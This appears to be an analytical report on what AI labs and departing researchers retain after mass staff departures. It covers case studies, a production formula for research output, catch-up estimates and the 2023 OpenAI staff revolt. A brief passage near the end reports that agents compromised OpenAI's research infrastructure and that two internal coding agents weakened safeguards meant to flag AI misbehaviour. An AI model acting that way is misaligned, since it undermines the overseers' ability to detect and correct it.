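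Inflection released its best model, Inflection-2.5, less than two weeks before its founders left. The company kept the model and its chatbot, Pi, and appointed a new chief executive. Within the year it had stopped competing to build frontier models and was selling AI systems to businesses. Adept also stopped training its own general models and focused on software for automating office work. These outcomes don't prove that the departures ended the companies' research, because both companies were small and faced rising training costs, and one reason to make a deal was that the next model would be hard to pay for.

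About 20 million people still used Character.AI each month in 2025. The company stopped trying to build its own large models and relied more on open-weight ones. Customers cared about the characters and the app, which the remaining employees could maintain. The company's later troubles with lawsuits and children's use of the service had little to do with a shortage of researchers.

Windsurf, which made a programming tool that depended heavily on other companies' models, allows an unusually direct comparison between the price of departing staff and the price of what they left behind. Three days after Google hired its chief executive and research leaders, the startup Cognition agreed to buy the rest, including the product, brand, customers and about 200 staff. Press reports put that price at around $250 million. If the two payments measured value, Google got about nine-tenths of Windsurf's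 worth in 40 people and a licence.

That share is too high to apply to a frontier lab. Cognition bought a company in crisis, over a weekend, after Google had obtained the right to use its technology. Windsurf also had no leading model of its own and no large supply of chips. But the product survived, and Cognition released a new coding model for it in October 2025, three months after the split.

The buyers' results varied with what they already had. Google already had Gemini, so it could put Shazeer to work immediately as one of the project's technical leaders. Gemini 2.0 Flash came out four months later and must have been well advanced when he arrived. He had about eight months to contribute to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which took first place in Chatbot Arena in March 2025.

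The Windsurf group released a working product, Antigravity, almost as quickly. It helped Google sell programming tools, but it didn't make the underlying models good at programming, and Nolan's sources still described Google as behind in August 2026. Google's position improved that October, 11 months after Antigravity's release. Gemini 4 Carbon, running in a version of Antigravity, came within three points of the best coding system that Artificial Analysis had tested.

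Microsoft took longest, even though it hired most of a team that had just trained a strong model together. Its MAI-1-preview model was trained on about 15,000 H100 chips and entered Chatbot Arena in 13th place, well short of the frontier. The delay was partly due to Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI, which until October 2025 limited Microsoft's freedom to build the most advanced systems by itself. Microsoft could also sell OpenAI's models, so it had less reason to hurry. An employer's contracts or priorities can therefore slow a team's restart even when the employer is wealthy.

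### People leave labs that are already slipping

As with the law firms, a decline can cause people to leave and then be mistaken for the result of their leaving. Google staff told Nolan that people left partly because they were frustrated at being behind, and also because rivals made large offers and they could get shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before those companies went public. Google had offered large bonuses to keep people, but long hours spent trying to catch up were exhausting some of them.

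Delays and departures can cause each other. A delay can lower morale and lead people to leave, which gives the remaining staff more work and less confidence in the next deadline. A before-and-after comparison can also understate the damage from departures, because a fast-growing company may recover for reasons unrelated to how well it replaced the people who left.

The departure of Anthropic's founders from OpenAI is the most useful case for separating the effect of losing staff from the effect of already falling behind, because they left over disagreements about OpenAI's direction while it was ahead. OpenAI's later success with GPT-4 is therefore fairly good evidence that a lab can lose a tenth of its staff, including much of a key team, and stay ahead. But OpenAI faced little competition in 2021 and had time to hire.

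## How can the lost share and the rebuild time be estimated?

No leading lab has lost most of its researchers, so past cases can't show directly what such a lab could still do. Economists have a standard formula for how an organisation's output depends on its equipment and staff, and several researchers have applied it to AI labs. Simpler arithmetic can estimate how long the people who left would need to catch up. Both calculations rely on numbers that nobody has measured well, so they are most useful for finding out which numbers matter.

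### A formula for research output

The formula is:

Y = [a × K^r + (1 − a) × L^r]^(1/r)

Y is the lab's research output, meaning how fast it finds better ways to build models. K is its research compute. L is its number of effective researchers, which counts people by how much they contribute. The weight a, between 0 and 1, sets how much compute matters compared with people.

The exponent r equals (s − 1) ÷ s, where s is the elasticity of substitution. If s is high, a lab short of people can make up for much of the shortage by running more experiments, but if s is low, the chips are of little use without people to design the experiments and interpret the results. Economists call the two inputs substitutes if s is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. When s is exactly 1, the formula becomes K^a × L^(1 − a).

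Suppose that K, L and Y all equal 1 before a walkout, that a is 0.5, and that the lab keeps all its compute. If half the effective staff leave and s is 2, then r is 0.5 and output falls to (0.5 + 0.5 × √0.5)², or 0.73. Other cases work out as follows:

| Share of effective staff who leave | Output if s = 2 | Output if s = 1 | Output if s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 50% | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
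| 80% | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| 95% | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.10 |

If a tenth of the staff leave, the value of s makes no visible difference. If half leave, the highest answer is only 9% above the lowest. But if 95% leave, the highest is nearly four times the lowest, so anyone predicting the result of a mass walkout has to choose a value for s.

The formula is also less believable at that extreme. With s at 2, a lab with no researchers would keep a quarter of its research output, which could only happen if something else did their work.

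With a at 0.5, the formula gives people and compute equal weight, so the leavers are in much the same position as the old lab. If they make up 95% of the researchers but can rent only 5% of the old lab's compute, their output is 0.36, 0.22 or about 0.1 of what the lab used to produce, depending on s. At the lowest value of s, the old lab and the new team would together produce about a fifth of the lab's former output until the old lab hired researchers or the new team got more compute.

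### When a few people do much of the work

L can fall by a much larger or smaller proportion than the headcount. Suppose five people in a lab of 100 researchers account for half of L and the other 95 share the rest equally. If only the five leave, or only the other 95, L halves and, with s at 1, output falls to 0.71. If 95 people leave including the five, output falls to 0.16.

Each of the five is worth 19 of the others in this example. Forethought's research note *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives some reason to think such large differences are possible. It cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster AI would progress if every researcher were as good as a lab's best instead of its median one. Their median guess was six times faster.

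With a at 0.5, the formula gives a sixfold gain only if a top researcher is worth 36 median ones when s is 1, or about 15 when s is 2. If s is 0.5, better staff can at most double output while compute stays the same. So either these eight people were far too optimistic or s is higher than 0.5. But eight guesses are weak evidence, and researchers may overrate the importance of research talent.

Adding up individuals also leaves out what a team has learned by working together. Five brilliant people who have never run the training clusters might be worth much less than half of L once everyone else has left.

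### Attempts to measure s

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) made the best-known attempt to measure s in AI. They wanted to know whether AI systems that do AI research could speed up progress without more chips, but s also matters for a walkout. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, covering headcount, wages, training compute and the price of renting chips.

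Whitfill and Wu infer s from how labs responded to prices. Over the decade, compute became far cheaper relative to researchers' pay. A lab that can easily use compute in place of people should respond by buying much more compute per employee, while a lab that needs the two in fixed proportions should barely change its mix. They found that compute per employee rose by 2.58% for each 1% rise in the ratio of wages to compute prices, which gives an s of 2.58.

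Whitfill and Wu also tried a different definition of K, because researchers may need experiments close in size to the largest models, and these take more compute as models grow. When they defined K as the number of frontier-sized experiments a lab could run, instead of its raw compute, their estimate of s was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in this model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that people and experiments are useful only in fixed proportions.

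It is hard to tell from the data which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for most labs' research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that final training runs were about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute. It defines training differently, but the gap between the two figures shows how uncertain the split is.

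The assumption that research compute is always a third of training compute does most harm to the frontier-experiment estimate. It means the number of frontier-sized experiments a lab can run never changes, and Whitfill and Wu warn that this could make the result badly wrong. It also puts training compute on both sides of the equation, which helps explain why the equation fits the data almost perfectly. The raw-compute estimate is less affected, but it fell to 1.49 when they used only data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 when they calculated compute prices another way, so it is uncertain whether people and raw compute are substitutes.

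The method also assumes that labs choose the cheapest mix of people and chips. A lab can't choose freely if it is short of good researchers or waiting for a data centre to open. The headcounts include sales and office staff, too. Both researchers later joined seven others to write *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which calls the findings inconclusive.

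Estimates of s from other industries are lower than the raw-compute estimate. Forethought reports about 0.7 for American manufacturing and roughly 0.45 to 0.87 in general, but argues that s for AI research is probably between 0.83 and 1. Researchers can learn from smaller experiments, stop failing ones early and make their code more efficient, while factories have fewer such options. The number of near-frontier experiments the world could run also fell over ten years without obviously slowing progress in AI methods, which is evidence against an s near zero.

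Putting these estimates into the formula, with a still at 0.5, gives:

| Basis for s | s | Output if half leave | Output if 95% leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whitfill and Wu, raw compute | 2.58 | 0.73 | 0.41 |
| Forethought, top of range | 1 | 0.71 | 0.22 |
| Forethought, bottom of range | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.18 |
| American manufacturing | 0.7 | 0.69 | 0.14 |
| Whitfill and Wu, frontier experiments | About 0 | 0.50 | 0.05 |

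Forethought's range is supported by the best arguments, but not by measurements. Forethought also warns that studies usually observe the ratio of labour to equipment changing by a factor of about two. A 95% loss of labour changes it by a factor of 20. Long-run estimates of s tend to be higher than short-run ones because firms reorganise around what they have, so a depleted lab might recover some output before hiring anyone.

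Departures from real labs don't help much in choosing between these values. If the 10% of OpenAI's staff who left around the end of 2020 accounted for 30% of its effective researchers, output would have fallen to between 0.82 and 0.84 for any s from 0.5 to 2. Nobody could detect a difference that small in the date of GPT-4. Inflection and Adept lost far more of their staff and stopped training frontier models, but they were also short of money.

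Researchers could get better evidence if labs cooperated. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams random amounts of staff and compute, though they admit this would be expensive. A cheaper method is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. To learn about walkouts, one would also ask them about losing half their staff, since losing current researchers may slow a lab more than adding new ones would speed it up.

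### What labs spend on staff and compute

The weight a is as uncertain as s, but spending gives a rough estimate of it. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a lab buys the cheapest mix of inputs for a given output, an input's share of spending equals the percentage by which output changes when that input changes by 1%. If staff account for 30% of the research budget, losing 1% of them should reduce output by about 0.3%.

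Labour accounts for about 70% of spending on ordinary research and development, according to American figures cited in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). AI labs spend a much smaller share on staff. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) separates the costs of hardware, energy and research staff, and according to Cunningham and colleagues, it found that staff made up about a third of the total.

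Company accounts also suggest that AI labs spend less on staff than on research compute. Epoch AI found that MiniMax spent $48 million on staff and $142 million on research compute in the first nine months of 2025, so staff made up 25% of the two combined. It found that Z.ai spent $72 million and $183 million in the first half of that year, which puts staff at 28%. In 2025, Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute and $2.9 billion on staff and everything else apart from serving customers, so its staff share was at most 41%. These staff costs include people who do no research, so researchers' share is lower still.

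With s at 1, the labour share changes the answer for a mass walkout about as much as the dispute over s does:

| Labour's share of research spending | Output if half leave | Output if 95% leave |
|---|---|---|
| 70%, as in ordinary research | 0.62 | 0.12 |
| 50%, as in the examples above | 0.71 | 0.22 |
| One-third | 0.79 | 0.37 |
| One-quarter | 0.84 | 0.47 |

The lower rows are probably too optimistic for the company. Spending shares show the effect of losing a few people, and a lab can cover for a few people more easily than for most of its staff. A lab that can't find more good researchers at any reasonable price will also spend less on them than they are worth to it. If labs misjudge what researchers contribute, their spending shares will be wrong too.

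### How quickly the old lab would fall behind

An output of 0.22 means that the lab finds new methods more slowly, not that its model becomes 22% as good. *Modeling a constant compute automated AI R&D process* points out that the formula covers a single period, while ideas accumulate over time. The lab keeps every method it has already found, as long as it still has people who can use it.

The rate of progress might fall less than research output, Y, does. Whitfill and Wu allow for researchers duplicating each other's work by raising Y to a power no greater than 1 before calculating the rate of progress. If the power were 0.5, a fall in Y to 22% of its old level would slow progress to 47% of its old rate.

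Models also improve because labs train them with more compute. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year and that better methods have cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of three to ten a year. Since the two effects multiply, better methods account for roughly 40–60% of progress. If a lab's research fell to 0.22 of its former rate but its training runs kept growing as usual, the lab would still progress at 53–69% of its old pace.

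After a year, such a lab would be four to six months behind where it would otherwise have been, or more than ten months behind if it couldn't make its training runs any bigger. A lab that lost half its effective staff would fall about 1.5 to 2 months behind if its training runs kept growing, and roughly seven to nine months behind if they didn't. The smaller delays require enough experienced people to run ever larger jobs and enough revenue to pay for those jobs, so a lab that had lost nearly everyone would probably be closer to ten months behind than four.

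### How long the leavers need

The catch-up formula introduced earlier can also start from a team's current position. If the team is g months behind the frontier and progresses at v times its pace, the gap shrinks by v − 1 months each month, so the time to catch up is:

g ÷ (v − 1)

A team that is 12 months behind a lab and moves 1.5 times as fast needs 24 months to catch up, or 36 months in total if it first spent 12 months building a competitive model. If it moves no faster than the lab, it never catches up.

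The answer is very sensitive to v. With the same 12-month gap, it is 12 months if v is 2, four years if v is 1.25 and ten years if v is 1.1. A small error in estimating a team's pace can therefore matter more than an error of several months in estimating how far behind it starts.

A team with little compute produces little research, but its v need not be below 1, because it can also copy what the leaders have found. In early 2025, Z.ai was spending less than a tenth as much on research compute as Anthropic's average rate for that year, yet its models were close to the leaders' by September 2026. Unless a dollar buys much more in China, most of Z.ai's progress must have come from using what others had found.

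Copying helps less as the gap closes, because there is less left to copy. Suppose a team starts 12 months behind with a v of 1.5, and its advantage in pace shrinks in proportion to the gap. After 24 months, when it would have caught up under the simple formula, it is still more than four months behind, and it never fully catches up. Open-weight models have a similar record; Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put them about four months behind closed ones. To close the remaining gap, a team needs enough people and chips to make its own discoveries.

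### Waiting for chips and people

A team's first delay usually comes before any research starts. Each month it waits adds a month to the gap, and that extra month takes another 1 ÷ (v − 1) months to close. With a v of 1.5, waiting one month for chips moves the catch-up date back by three months, one for the wait and two to close the extra gap.

A famous team may find it harder to get chips than money. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) judged from Anthropic's case that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier compute. Chips were scarce even for established companies in spring 2026. According to Tech Brew's *The great compute crunch* (2026), OpenAI closed its Sora video model partly to free up computing power, and Anthropic metered use during busy hours.

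Waits for chips have varied widely. xAI assembled 100,000 chips in 122 days, while Thinking Machines Lab agreed in March 2026 to a large order that would start arriving in early 2027. The amount of compute a team needs also keeps rising. Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. If a team left Anthropic, ordered as much compute as Anthropic had that day, and received it a year later, the team would have about a quarter of the compute Anthropic had by then.

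The old lab's equivalent problem is hiring. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* estimates that OpenAI's headcount doubled each year and Anthropic's grew 2.4-fold a year. At those rates, a lab that had lost half its staff could return to its old headcount in a year or less, but one that had lost 95% would need 3.4 to 4.3 years. A rich company could probably grow faster than that from a small base, though it would have few experienced people left to train the recruits.

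### The formula and the dated cases

The table collects the dates from the earlier sections. Months run from each company's founding, or in Meta's case from July 2025, when most of its recruits were arriving. Where a team matched the frontier it started from and later caught up, v is the total time to catch up divided by the time between those two points.

| Team | Months to match the starting frontier | Months to catch up | Pace, v |
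|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 11–19 | 38–41 | 1.4–2.0 |
| xAI | 17 | 23–28 | 2.5–3.8 |
| Mistral | 15 | Not yet | Below 1 after matching |
| Meta's new team | 9 or fewer | Not yet; about 3 months behind after 14 | About 1.5 in mid-2026 |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Unclear; first model after 17 | Not yet | Unknown |
| Inflection's team at Microsoft | Unclear; first notable model after 17 | Not by then | Unknown |
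| SSI | No model after 29 | Unknown | Unknown |

Anthropic's timeline is close to the worked example of 12 months to match and 36 to catch up. This doesn't confirm the formula, because Anthropic's v was estimated from the same dates. Testing the formula would require estimating v early, then checking whether the team reached each point when predicted.

Meta's progress provides a rough test of that kind. Its lag fell from about four months in July 2026 to three in September, which implies a v of 1.5 and means it would catch up with the frontier around March 2027. But by November its models were well behind on a harder set of tests. Either its pace had dropped because there was less to copy, or the earlier tests had understated its lag. A constant v looks doubtful in both cases.

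Matching times vary much less than the teams' later progress. The four teams with known matching times took between nine and 19 months, despite very different funding. Afterwards, Mistral lost ground, while xAI advanced at more than twice the frontier's pace.

The estimated time to catch up is 12 months using the fastest known matching time and xAI's highest v, and about five years using a matching time of 17 months and Anthropic's lowest v. No team has caught up in close to 12 months. Catching up could also take longer than five years, because both values of v come from the two teams that succeeded.

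## Do departures matter less when AI does more of the research?

The formula for research output includes only human researchers. By late 2026, though, AI models were also doing part of the research at the leading labs. A company that holds the weights and the chips therefore keeps some of its research capacity when its staff leave. The people who leave can pay for publicly available models, but these are usually weaker than the ones their old lab uses in house. How much this helps the company depends on the size of that gap, and on how much the models can do without the people who directed them.

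### How much of the research models do

Anthropic told investors in its October 2026 filing that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code in September. In the third quarter, each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. Yet Anthropic said in August that AI had made its research significantly faster but probably not twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). In 2025, Redwood Research guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code, because models make it easy to produce code of little value.

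A more useful figure is the share of research that Claude leads, which Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* puts at 26% in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic based the estimate on ratings by its own models. People supervised the work that Claude led, so the company could not have done a quarter of its research without staff.

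OpenAI measures how often its agents, models that carry out tasks on a computer, finish researchers' tasks without help. In October they completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to customers. After a walkout, a lab could therefore leave some monitoring to agents but would still need engineers to improve the serving code, which brings in its revenue.

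Researchers now use agents heavily. In October, the median OpenAI researcher's agent use came to $2,400 a day at list prices, and use at the 90th percentile came to $23,000. In mid-August, the figures were just over $600 and $7,000 (OpenAI, *Research acceleration*, 2026). Part of the increase came from a switch to more expensive models. By August, agents were running for 3.1 working days for every day a person worked, though running time is a poor measure of what they achieved.

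OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their frontier coding agents. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or 30% of its compute. If the researchers are right, a team with the agents and 60% of its people does at least as well as a full team without them. In the formula for research output, with s at 1, these answers imply that labour has a weight of about 0.41 and that the agents are worth about a fifth of the team's output. But the question was hypothetical, and researchers who imagine losing 40% of their team may picture losing its least useful members, while a walkout could take the best ones.

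It is also unclear how much higher productivity speeds up a lab's overall progress, since experiments still take time and chips. Anthropic reported that its staff were about four times as productive with a new model, and estimated that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times that gain. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* doubts the fourfold figure, but guesses that speeding up researchers' work about fivefold would double progress.

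### What leavers can buy

A lab can use a new model for its own research before selling it, as The Rundown AI points out. The length of this head start varies. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 seven months before the public could use it. But OpenAI was still running training experiments on GPT-6 Astra in early August 2026, and outsiders were testing the model by September.

OpenAI's task figures allow a rough estimate of the effect of such a gap. Agents' success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks rose by about 3.3 percentage points a month between March and October. At that pace, agents two months behind would complete about 39% of these tasks unaided instead of 46%, and agents seven months behind would complete about 23%. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so the true effect could be larger or smaller.

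Leavers also have to pay more for AI agents than their old lab does. If 50 researchers each used $2,400 worth of agents a day for 250 working days, the bill at list prices would be $30 million a year. At $23,000 a day, it would be almost $290 million. A spinout that had raised $1 billion could easily afford the first bill, but the second would use up more than a quarter of that money each year. The old lab pays only what it costs to run its own models, although this takes up chips that it could use for experiments or customers.

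A supplier can also refuse to serve a competitor. In August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude, saying that OpenAI's staff had broken its terms of service, which bar customers from using Claude to build competing products. A new lab could use open-weight models, which no supplier can withdraw, but they are about four months behind the best public models. A team that joins another frontier lab avoids this problem because it can use that lab's internal models.

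Agents could still make it easier for a small group to start again. Technical teams at OpenAI used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell in 2026 as agents took over the troubleshooting, and one team stopped holding the sessions. A spinout without a specialist in some area could get similar help from a public model, an option the British scientists who came home from Los Alamos didn't have. But the old lab probably gains more, because its agents can read its existing code and records.

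### Agents still need people to direct them

OpenAI sorted its agents' work into six phases of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating the results. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. People also had to step in during more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that in November the company still described humans as central to AI development.

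If agents depend on direction, a lab can keep all of them and still lose most of their work. Take an invented lab where agents do three-quarters of the research labour and people do the rest. If 95% of the people leave, the labour that remains depends on how many agents each remaining person can direct:

| How much direction agents need | Research labour left |
|---|---|
| None | 76% |
| Some, and each remaining person can direct four times as many agents as before | 16% |
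| Some, and each remaining person can direct only as many agents as before | 5% |

In the last case the agents don't protect the company, because it would also have kept 5% of its labour if people had done all the work. The company also loses more work with each departure than it used to, because the agents that the person was directing stop working.

The top tenth of OpenAI's researchers use almost ten times as much agent time, by value, as the median researcher. Some people can apparently direct far more agents than most of their colleagues do, though it is unclear whether they get ten times as much done. Expertise seems to help people get more work from agents. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines about 400,000 sessions with its coding tool. People made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of those about how to do it.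 The more a user knew about the subject, the more work Claude did for each instruction. Few of these users worked at frontier labs, but the result suggests that a lab would lose more agent work if experts left than if the same number of beginners did.

People have to supervise AI agents as well as direct them. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service that its training relied on, after it discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. In October it reported that two internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag bad behaviour by AI. A lab that had lost most of its staff would have fewer people to catch such problems, so it might have to run fewer agents or accept more risk.

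xAI may already show that computing power is of little use without enough people to direct it. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* argues that the company couldn't make use of its Colossus 1 data centre as key staff left, and handed it to Anthropic. But renting out chips during a shortage is also good business, so the deal doesn't prove that xAI lacked the people to use them.

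### Can models choose what to work on?

A lab that had lost staff would need fewer people if its models could also choose the research direction. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested part of this ability by asking models to pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and ten safety researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test used 92 pairs of proposals in which a researcher strongly and confidently preferred one. Other researchers' scores matched that preference about 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched it 60% of the time. The other models did no better than chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the leading models on general tests of agents.

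The test is small, with a margin of error of about ten points for each model. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on pairs whose proposals answered different questions. When both proposals answered the same question, models tended to favour the one that followed the question more closely, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 also improved from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, so some of the gap may close with more computation.

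The human scores are not a very reliable standard either. Baig and colleagues report that researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time before discussing the proposals. The researchers had an average of six minutes for each of 15 proposals, and a reader of *TASTE* objected that neither people nor models had enough time to form a considered opinion. The researchers had six months to four years of experience in AI safety, so most were junior to the people who choose a frontier lab's largest training runs. Nobody ran the proposed projects, so a model that disagreed with the researchers might sometimes have been right. A better test would use proposals a lab had already tried and score people and models on how well they predicted the results.

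In results published in November 2026, Epoch AI graded six recent models by hand on its own work, and none met the standard it expects of its employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of public tests. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which would be a serious weakness in a lab that relied on models to review other models. Epoch AI studies the industry and doesn't train frontier models, so this is indirect evidence about how well models could run a lab.

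Models do better at smaller decisions. Anthropic compared Claude's choice of the next step with the researcher's at difficult moments in real research sessions. Claude matched the researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. A project consists of many such choices, so this improvement could let a lab keep its existing projects going with fewer people. But a model that can continue a sensible experiment may still be unable to tell that the lab should abandon the whole project. On the present evidence, a lab would have more trouble replacing its research leaders with models than replacing the same number of engineers.

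### Why researchers are in demand and worried

Evidence from the labour market seems mixed. Labs competed harder for leading researchers in 2026 even as they tried to automate research, and Axios says they place extraordinary value on the very few people who can direct it. But Axios also reports that some of these researchers fear losing their bargaining power once AI does more of the work of building new models. Tara Shulman, a financial adviser to newly rich technology workers, said that engineers with a lot of company stock often ask her what would happen if their lucrative careers changed.

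Both sides can be right, because today's pay reflects what a researcher can contribute now and the fear is about the future. As long as models can carry out research but can't direct it well, each good decision guides more agents and chips than it would have a few years ago. Meta's recruits needed to make its equipment only about 1% more useful to pay for themselves. If a lab's research compute triples over the next year, equally good choices will be worth three times as much. But if a model can make those choices by then, the researcher's contribution may be worth very little, even though the decisions matter more.

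A lab might therefore pay a great deal for someone it expects to need for only two years, especially if it thinks those years will decide which company leads. The researcher has an equally good reason to take the money now. High pay isn't a reliable measure of a researcher's judgement, though, because labs also pay to attract a recruit's colleagues and to weaken a rival. Labs are also bidding for only a few people. Demand for researchers who mostly write code could fall while pay for those who choose projects rises, which would make the number of departures an even worse measure of what a lab had lost.

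Staff who might leave together are in a similar position. Their threat to leave is strongest while the lab still needs them to direct the models, so those who expect to lose that leverage have a reason to use it early. Anthropic and OpenAI are both trying to end this dependence. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as saying that the company must get AI to improve AI or lose to its rivals, and OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028. The Decoder describes Anthropic's most extreme scenario as one in which only compute would limit the pace of progress. In that case, a walkout would barely slow the old lab's research, and the main problem for those who left would be getting enough chips.

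## What would OpenAI keep if most of its staff left, in 2023 and now?

When OpenAI's staff threatened to leave for Microsoft in November 2023, AI agents did almost none of OpenAI's research, and Microsoft already ran the chips the staff used. If the staff had left, the board would have kept a famous product with hardly anyone to maintain it. OpenAI is now several times larger and buys computing power from several companies, so a repeat would probably go differently.

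### The threat and the offer

In 2023 a nonprofit controlled OpenAI, and on Friday 17 November its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. The company's president, Greg Brockman, and its head of research, Jakub Pachocki, resigned within hours. By the end of Monday, 747 of 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to join Microsoft unless the remaining directors resigned and brought Altman back, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Ilya Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal as a director, also signed the letter.

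In the text of the letter published by MoneyCentral, the signatories wrote that they "may choose to resign", which did not commit anyone to leaving. They also wrote that Microsoft had assured them of jobs for all OpenAI employees at a new subsidiary.

Microsoft had prepared the subsidiary in about a day. By Saturday evening, its lawyers had the papers ready to file on Monday morning, according to GeekWire's review of more than 200 documents from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft, which went to trial in spring 2026. Microsoft also estimated that taking in the OpenAI team would cost roughly $25 billion, enough to match their pay and the shares they had been promised but did not yet own. Gulf News' *Microsoft boss 'proud' of profit-making OpenAI investment* (2026) attributes this estimate to one of OpenAI's co-founders, probably by mistake. GeekWire and The American Bazaar both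 report that Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, confirmed in a deposition that the estimate was Microsoft's own.

The sum is about $32 million per employee and is almost twice the $13 billion Microsoft had invested in OpenAI. The shares the staff stood to lose were also claims on OpenAI's models and customers, so the sum doesn't measure what their skills were worth.

Helen Toner, another director who had voted to dismiss Altman, testified that Microsoft's offer "significantly increased the credibility" of the threat. *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) also quotes her as saying that it gave Altman much more leverage to demand his job back. Piedmont Exedra reports that Sutskever testified he changed sides because he feared the instability would destroy OpenAI. Altman was chief executive again by Tuesday night.

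Current and former employees later told Business Insider that the threat to leave was a bluff, and some said they had felt pressure to sign, according to Wccftech. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023) reports that many thought Microsoft was slow and bureaucratic. Employees were also about to sell some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and Fortune (2023) judged that sale almost certain to fall through unless Altman returned. So they had a good reason to sign even if they did not want to work for Microsoft.

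But these interviews came after the staff had won, when they had nothing to lose by admitting to a bluff. Altman, at least, wrote in a post that he had decided on Sunday evening to join Microsoft (Nadella, 2023, *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella*). The directors had to decide without knowing how many of the signatories meant it. Even if only a third did, about 250 people would have left, three times the share of staff that OpenAI lost when Anthropic's founders went.

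### Why Microsoft was unlike a new lab

A spinout lab's founders must find chips, write their own code and avoid using their old employer's secrets. Microsoft's contracts with OpenAI had already dealt with much of this. Microsoft was OpenAI's only supplier of computing power, and it had an exclusive licence to use and sell OpenAI's technology, although OpenAI could sell it too. According to Piedmont Exedra, Microsoft was also entitled to OpenAI's "know-how" and could place 20 full-time employees inside the company, a limit that would later rise to one for every ten OpenAI employees.

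The right to place employees matters because, as the laser builders found, people learn some skills only by working beside someone who has them. But 20 people could not have learned the jobs of 770. Microsoft also had no authority over what those 770 did. Nadella testified that the agreements gave it broad access to the technology but not operational control (RCPmag, 2026).

The licence would also have helped the staff, because at Microsoft they could have kept using whatever it covered. An engineer who moves to an ordinary competitor has to leave the old lab's methods behind.

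During the crisis Nadella went further, claiming that Microsoft already had the people, compute and data to carry on without OpenAI. "We have everything," he said. He was right about the compute. In *Microsoft Swallows OpenAI's Core Team* (2023), written that Monday, Patel and Nishball estimated that Microsoft would buy more than 400,000 AI chips over the following year. He was also right that Microsoft could keep serving customers, since it held GPT-4's weights and already sold products that used them. In court he said a similar boast from the same interview meant that the technology would not disappear if OpenAI imploded, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*.

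His claim about the data is less certain. OpenAI's training data and code were stored on Microsoft's machines, but Patel and Nishball could not establish whether Microsoft had the legal right to use them.

The claim about people was true only if OpenAI's staff joined Microsoft. Nadella told the jury in 2026 that Microsoft had been "outsourcing essentially a lot of the core IP development" and had taken on a "massive dependency" on OpenAI. He added that Microsoft couldn't afford a second supercomputer for its own AI teams, GeekWire reports. He had reasons to give different accounts, since he was calming customers in 2023 and stressing the risk Microsoft had taken in 2026. But Microsoft's later record supports the testimony. Even with most of Inflection's staff, it needed 17 months to release a notable language model. Microsoft also considered spending $25 billion on OpenAI's employees, which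 it would have had little reason to do if it already had everything.

### Who would have held what a week later

Suppose that all 747 signatories had moved to Microsoft by 27 November, a week after the letter. The two sides would have held roughly the following:

| | OpenAI under its board | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| People | 23 who had not signed | 747, plus Altman and Brockman |
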